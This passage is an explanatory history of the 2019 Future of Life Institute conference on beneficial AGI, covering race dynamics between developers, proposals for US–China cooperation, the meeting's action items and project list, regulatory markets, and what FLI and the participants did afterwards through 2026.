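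Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi had also studied past attempts at international control of powerful technologies. They found that scientists could have political power and help states to cooperate, and that radical proposals were possible. But they also found that secrecy badly distorted what people knew, that fear and secrecy brought political power at home, and that cooperation depended on trust. Dafoe now works on these problems at one of the competitors, Google DeepMind, where he is director of frontier safety and governance.

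### Many competitions or one race

Ó hÉigeartaigh opened *AGI*, his talk on racing and cooperating, by quoting Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world and China's stated aim of building a "first-mover advantage". He then questioned whether there was a single race. Countries were competing over national strategies and military uses, and companies over talent, products and emerging markets. These contests had different and changing leaders, and competition could encourage innovation as well as concentrate power.

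Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AGI might be different. It was still speculative in 2019, but at some point it might seem imminent. Competitors might then believe that there could not be many winners and that nobody could ever catch whoever came first. That belief could start an AGI race even if it was false. He worried about safety, fairness, lost cooperation between experts, rising international tension and what would happen if somebody won.

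A simple model, which is not from the talk, shows how much the belief matters. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one rushes, that one finishes first. AGI built carefully is safe. AGI built in a rush causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case both developers get 0. If there is no catastrophe, the first to finish gets 1 and the other gets a share *b*.

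If a developer's rival is careful, being careful is worth (1 + *b*)/2 to the developer and rushing is worth 1 − *p*, so the developer does better by rushing whenever *p* is less than (1 − *b*)/2. If the loser gets nothing, a developer gains by rushing at any risk of catastrophe below 50%. If the loser gets 0.8, that threshold falls to 10%. With a 20% risk, the outcomes for one developer are as follows:

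| Own choice | Loser gets 0, rival careful | Loser gets 0, rival rushes | Loser gets 0.8, rival careful | Loser gets 0.8, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Rush | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

When the winner takes everything, each side does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If the benefits are shared, caution becomes the best choice against a careful rival, but rushing is still the best choice against a rival who rushes. Each side therefore needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

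Ó hÉigeartaigh's ideal, which addressed the winner-take-all problem, was for AGI to come from a "globally cooperative venture", safe and controlled, with people around the world convinced that they would share in the benefits. He left open how a joint project or a benefits agreement would work, and asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal proved impossible. For now, he suggested giving attention to rhetoric, models of openness, global engagement and historical precedents.

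### The role-play

On Friday morning, Shahar Avin gave the workshop a talk on AGI scenarios, and groups then spent an hour working through them. Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* gives the example of advising "Bob", the head of a company that wants to develop AGI. Players felt they lacked tools even in seemingly powerful positions. Poor coordination between sectors, and even within a single group, made it harder for them to act decisively.

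Setting up channels for monitoring and communication gave players more agency. Cussins also reported that global players had an incentive to cooperate to realise the technology's benefits and prevent catastrophes.

A short game among people who had come to discuss beneficial AGI is poor evidence that real rivals would cooperate. Few of the players had run a government or a large company. Their frustration is more informative, since even people who favoured cooperation found it hard to organise.

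### Tse's case for cooperation with China

On Sunday, two panels discussed opportunities for cooperation. Jason Matheny, Charlotte Stix, Cyrus Hodes and Bing Song spoke on the panel about governments. Jason Si, Francesca Rossi, Andrey Ustyuzhanin, Martina Kunz and Teddy Collins spoke on the panel about universities and companies, which Tse moderated.

Tse had already made his own case on Saturday. Tse (2019), in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, argued that Chinese researchers and officials had accepted three grounds for coordination:

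- AGI is a serious possibility in the coming decades. Chinese respondents to an international survey of AI experts had given a median forecast of 28 years, and a Tencent vice-president had named AGI as one of the three strategic directions of the company's AI laboratory.
- AGI carries great risks. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, had said that serious researchers should not touch "strong AI", and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang had warned that AI might irreversibly end humanity.
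- Cooperation can benefit both sides. President Xi Jinping had called for deeper international cooperation on AI in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and Vice-Premier Liu He had called it inevitable.

The quotations show that concern about AGI extended beyond the West. They are weaker evidence about policy, because Tse chose them to support his case and the two politicians were speaking about AI in general. Tencent's interest in AGI is as good a reason to fear a race as to expect cooperation. Tse later played down the company's commitment. He said Chinese companies cared more about products and near-term profit, and that the head of Tencent's laboratory, who was interested in ideas related to AGI, had left for a university.

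Tse proposed four routes to coordination. Researchers could work together on technical safety, building on partnerships such as the one between Huawei and Berkeley. Companies could join international alliances, as Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI. Researchers could also form an international community, and institutions could look for ethical principles they shared. Tencent's principles already included a precaution that any future AGI should serve the interests of humanity. Language was an obstacle because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of "safe" AI can refer to either.

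Tse's topics for further work included a "Track II dialogue in AGI safety" between China and the United States. Track II talks are held between people outside government, such as scholars and retired officials, who can explore ideas without committing their countries.

In his later talk, Tse argued that coordination depends on common knowledge of a shared danger, meaning each side knows that the other knows about it. He cited Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers saw AI as a threat to humankind. He praised OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and help it instead. But he had no answer for how a state could verify that a rival had not used some AI technology. He set aside industrial espionage, civil liberties and the links between China's civilian and military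 research. He also worried that visa restrictions would cut off contact between researchers.

### US–China contacts since the conference

The kind of dialogue Tse wanted began within the year. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started unofficial talks on AI and international security. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026, along with three joint efforts to report on terminology. Their account does not connect the talks with the Puerto Rico meeting, and the subject was wider than AGI. But Xiao wrote that unofficial dialogues between the two countries had covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks.

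Governments moved more slowly. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting stalled, and advises both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says that agreeing on even this one principle took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

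President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new official dialogue. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

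Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

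Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, had predicted little agreement at the September summit, and Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that nobody had signed anything in May. The United States and China have also kept competing while they talk. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is close to the reasoning Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Both countries also declined to join an international declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

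Supporters of the talks reply that rivals can cooperate while still competing. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accepted that neither country was ready to slow down but thought they still had plenty to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, excluding export controls. Xiao thought even this could matter because, as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. It could then retaliate for an accident.

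The record so far supports a modest case for cooperation. The United States and China have talked, agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons and promised a channel for emergencies. They have not announced any limit on developing AGI, any joint project to build it or any plan to share its benefits. The players in Puerto Rico found both communication and monitoring useful, but of these the two governments have agreed only to communication. An incident channel could help explain an accident, but it would not show either side whether the other was cutting corners on safety. Sun, writing in the same Tsinghua collection as Xiao, still saw verification and a lack of trust as obstacles in arms control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

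## What participants proposed and what followed

On the afternoon of 4 January, two workshop panels turned to practical steps. One discussed which institutions and platforms the field needed, and the other discussed standards, laws and agreements. The next morning Cussins gave the whole conference a list of ten action items:

1. Hold targeted conferences.
2. Create anonymous markets for whistleblowing.
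3. Establish new stories about AI in the media.
4. Find credible ways for AI organisations to signal that they deserve trust.
5. Agree on a single framework for social responsibility in AI, with progress that people can track.
6. Help social scientists and civic groups to use machine learning.
7. Introduce a system of governance that relies on private regulators.
8. Identify early wins in AI policy that will carry over to more advanced systems.
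9. Document the impact and performance of machine-learning models better.
10. Build on what AI policies around the world already have in common.

The slides contain only headings, so it is unclear, for example, who would pay whom in a market for whistleblowing. Still, the proposals on whistleblowing, trust, social responsibility and documentation are all meant to let outsiders, including rivals in a race, check what a developer is doing, and nothing on the list would limit or delay AGI itself.

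On the last morning, participants had 20 minutes to rank the action items electronically. Gronlund listed the vote in the programme but gave no result, and FLI's later newsletters do not give one either. These sources therefore don't show which proposals had broad support and which had only one enthusiastic advocate.

The meeting also seems to have issued no joint text comparable to the 2015 letter or the 2017 principles. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Six Month Report* (2019) names a document from each of the earlier meetings but none from this one. Kumar's *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (2020) counts the conference among the year's highlights but mentions no document either. Judging by the programme, this may be because FLI built the destination panels around disagreements and scheduled no drafting session.

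### The project list

At a strategy meeting in San Francisco in June 2019, Aguirre reported that the conference had resulted in more than two dozen project concepts, though some were already in progress beforehand. He added that at least a dozen had no clear leader or institutional home. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes beneficial technologies, ran the meeting, and Aguirre's summary appears in the meeting's report, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues.

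Aguirre considered three projects the most developed:

- an international agreement to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, led by FLI;
- a platform for forecasting progress in AI and other technologies, led by FLI, the forecasting site Metaculus and a group called Parallel;
- the windfall clause for sharing extreme AI profits, led by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Three more had begun but still needed staff, money and ideas:

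- institutions to spend the windfall, which would make up by far the largest charity in history;
- standards or laws for AI agents with a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must treat a user's interests as their own;
- a large government-funded centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, where countries would develop advanced AI together, starting with health.

The most developed projects all began before the meeting. FLI had launched a pledge against autonomous weapons in July 2018. Aguirre's conference biography already listed him as a co-founder of Metaculus, and Dafoe's conference slides already included the windfall clause. GovAI's annual report for 2019 listed a full paper on the clause. Dafoe and Jade Leung, two of the paper's six authors, had attended the meeting.

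Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons have moved slowly since the conference. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing international rules, but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

Aguirre thought the main shortage was of capable people to lead projects. On the Future of Life Institute's December 2019 podcast *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, he said some of the projects were "gathering dust" because there were too few people to do them. He did not think the field was short of ideas, and he thought money was a smaller constraint than in much of the non-profit world. FLI also had more than 1,000 potential volunteers on file.

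### Two readings of the meeting's influence

FLI's leaders thought the meeting had mattered. Tegmark wrote in February, in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), that he looked forward to building for years on the collaborations and initiatives that had emerged from it. Aguirre said on the podcast that he could easily imagine very influential things in 10 or 15 years that were "born right at that meeting". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote that its researchers had helped shape the AI-risk community's agenda for the next two years. All of these people had organised or attended the meeting and were writing or speaking within a year of it, so they were partly predicting its influence. But a meeting can have influence through friendships and shared priorities that nobody documents, especially when most of its conversations are confidential.

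The same people might have done the same work without the conference. FLI invited them because they already worked on AI or its consequences, and they had other chances to meet. Within six months, the Cambridge centre's staff also helped to run a workshop on AI safety at a major AI conference, attended a meeting of the Partnership on AI and took part in a governance forum in Dubai. Aguirre's diagnosis also suggests that the conference did not have a large effect. If there were already plenty of ideas but too few people to lead them, two dozen more ideas would have helped little unless the conference also persuaded people to lead them.

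Participants in such meetings sometimes give them explicit credit. At a Carnegie Council (2018) event, a speaker traced the project under discussion to FLI's 2015 conference. The table sorts later work by whether there is similar credit for the 2019 conference. FLI's involvement does not count as a link, since it would connect the conference to everything FLI has done since. To fall under "Same people or same idea", work must involve a conference participant from outside FLI or closely match an action item.

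| Link to the conference | Later work |
|---|---|
| A source credits the conference | Aguirre's project list, including the windfall clause |
| Same people or same idea | Regulatory markets; the Cambridge workshop on trust; new stories about AI; cooperative AI; the Augmented Intelligence Summit; advice to the UN on digital cooperation; the 2023 pause letter; the 2025 superintelligence statement; the AI Safety Index |
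| Only later in time | FLI's grants from 2021 on; its work on the EU AI Act; its AGI forum in Washington; the Pro-Human AI Declaration |

### Regulatory markets and other action items

Gillian Hadfield sat on the workshop panel about standards and laws. A few months later, according to a Future of Life Institute report, she and Jack Clark of OpenAI had a paper on "regulatory markets", a proposal for private regulators, at the safe machine learning workshop that Krakovna co-organised.

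Clark and Hadfield described the system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. AI developers must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, develops tests and monitors its clients, while the government checks that the regulator achieves the required outcomes. For example, the government might require that AI used in hiring does not discriminate, and leave regulators to work out how best to ensure this. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would draw money and talent into inventing better methods of regulation, which governments might struggle to do fast enough to keep up with AI.

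Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answered that regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence. This works only if the government can detect failures. Suppose that superficial testing saves a regulator $2 million and wins it another $3 million in business, while losing its licence would cost it $20 million. The regulator profits from superficial testing unless the government has at least a 25% chance of catching it. A government that cannot evaluate AI systems well enough to regulate developers directly may also find it hard to evaluate their regulators.

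*Both eyes open* (2023) modelled such a market mathematically, with one population of regulators and another of AI companies. The basic model assumes a single government that can make every company use at least one regulator. No government has that power over the whole world, so the model does not solve the problem of an international race.

Hadfield may have had this idea before the Puerto Rico conference. She and Clark wrote in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that they were building on a model she had introduced for the global economy, and her conference biography already listed a book on reinventing law for that economy. Clark does not appear in the participants' booklet.

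Some later events closely resemble other action items. In April 2019, Shahar Avin co-led a two-day workshop on trust in AI development, where participants surveyed existing ways of building trust and planned research on new ones. In June, Tasha McCauley and Allison Duettmann, who had both been in Puerto Rico, helped chair a session at the Foresight meeting on how to talk about AI. The session covered a Partnership on AI project to replace stories of murderous machines with stories of attractive, achievable futures. The descriptions of these events do not mention the Puerto Rico conference.

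*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) is a research agenda on how AI could help people and machines to cooperate. Its acknowledgements name at least six of the 2019 participants, including Bostrom, Leike and Hadfield, and credit seminars at GovAI. They do not credit the conference, although a debt to it would normally appear there.

### The Augmented Intelligence Summit

FLI helped host another event on the long-term future of AI in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* lists four organisers, three of whom had been in Puerto Rico: Aguirre, McCauley and Gaia Dempsey, who runs the consultancy 7th Future. Ten of the 14 featured speakers had also been there. Unlike the January meeting, the summit was open to applicants as well as invited guests.

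Participants at the summit explored a fictional "Earth 2045" that was meant to be both plausible and desirable (Gronlund, 2019, *AIS Program*). Small groups first imagined a day in the life of someone living there, then worked out what systems that world would need in areas such as health care, education and democracy. Next, some teams attacked the imagined world while others defended it, and Avin ran a simulation in which groups pursued their own goals within it. Finally, participants pitched projects that might help bring such a world about.

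The summit shared people and methods with the conference but probably did not result from it. FLI announced the summit on 24 January, less than three weeks after the conference ended, and a four-day event with a venue and speakers usually takes longer to prepare. Kumar reported on both events in the same newsletter without connecting them. FLI's events list includes no second summit.

### FLI's grants

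The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it awarded $2 million in AGI safety grants to 10 projects in July 2018, before the conference, with money from Elon Musk. The 181 applicant teams had asked for $47 million, so FLI could fund about 4% of that. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Dafoe's governance programme and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, who was studying how to control a theoretical model of general intelligence. Other recipients worked on breaking hard questions into smaller ones, on safe robots and on incentives to honour safety agreements during an AI race.

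Six of the ten project leaders attended the conference six months later: Dafoe, Owain Evans, José Hernández-Orallo, James Miller, Dorsa Sadigh and Joshua Tenenbaum. The grants may have influenced the guest list, but not the other way around.

FLI announced its next large programme, $25 million for reducing existential risk, in July 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. It has since funded fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. In October 2024, it used its newsletter to announce a $1.5 million grant for research on how global risks interact. FLI's *Events work* credits its conferences as a group with prompting its grant programmes. That is plausible for the 2015 meeting, since Musk made his first gift within days of it, but no specific evidence links the later funding to the 2019 conference.

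### FLI's policy work

FLI was already active in policy before the conference, particularly at the United Nations, where it argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. During 2019 it expanded this work, sending comments to the European Commission's expert group on AI and to the American standards agency NIST, and taking part in the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. Several conference participants were involved in the same processes through other organisations. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Haydn Belfield helped write the Cambridge centre's advice to the UN panel, one of five submissions the panel highlighted from more than 150. Tallinn and Rossi already belonged to the European expert group before the conference.

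FLI later followed the EU's AI Act closely and still publishes a newsletter about it. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

FLI also began to make demands that were not among the action items. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio and Russell signed both. At the 2019 conference, FLI had held a 20-minute panel on whether to build superintelligence. Laboratories did not pause in 2023. In *We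 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is far less than either text demanded.

The AI Safety Index, in which FLI grades companies on safety, resembles the proposed framework for tracking social responsibility. FLI can grade companies without their agreement, and a bad grade can embarrass them. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Musk's company SpaceXAI received an F in the edition current in July 2026, even though Musk had funded FLI's early grants. The bad grade did not make the company more open, as it released a new model that month without publishing any safety information.

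In September 2025, FLI and the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a discussion much like the one in Puerto Rico. Speakers disagreed about when AGI would come and warned against treating American competition with China as a simple race. They wanted the government to take steps that would be useful under any forecast. The resulting policy options included independent testing of advanced systems, channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. FLI paid for the forum as part of an 18-month project on AI and global risk, which the two organisations concluded in May 2026 (Federation of American Scientists,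 2026).

FLI has also returned to holding meetings that produce a joint text, but with very different guests. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 political and community leaders in New Orleans, including church leaders, trade unionists, progressives and supporters of Donald Trump, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). AFP reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. FLI followed this with a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it described in its October newsletter.

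In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), more than 80% of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. The poll asked them to choose between opposing statements, so the wording of the alternative matters a good deal. By then FLI was seeking support from the general public and organised labour, neither of which was included in the 2019 meeting.

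### Participants' later roles

Several participants later gained influence over leading AI companies. Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board the same year, and McCauley also served on it. McCauley's conference biography mentions only her work in robotics and virtual models of cities, but Duettmann and colleagues listed her under OpenAI. In November 2023, she and Toner were among the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and both left the board after he returned.

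Others went on to scrutinise the companies or advise governments. Elizabeth Barnes, a research assistant at DeepMind in 2019, founded METR, whose measurements of AI agents have become a standard reference. Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation. Besides founding LawZero, Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments.

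At least six of the 2019 participants also responded to a later survey of experts, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They include Dafoe and Iason Gabriel, who gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind, as well as Holden Karnofsky and Gillian Hadfield.

Of these careers, only Jared Brown's led directly to FLI. Brown, the congressional analyst, was already working with FLI before he went to Puerto Rico, and by December 2019 he was its senior adviser for government affairs.
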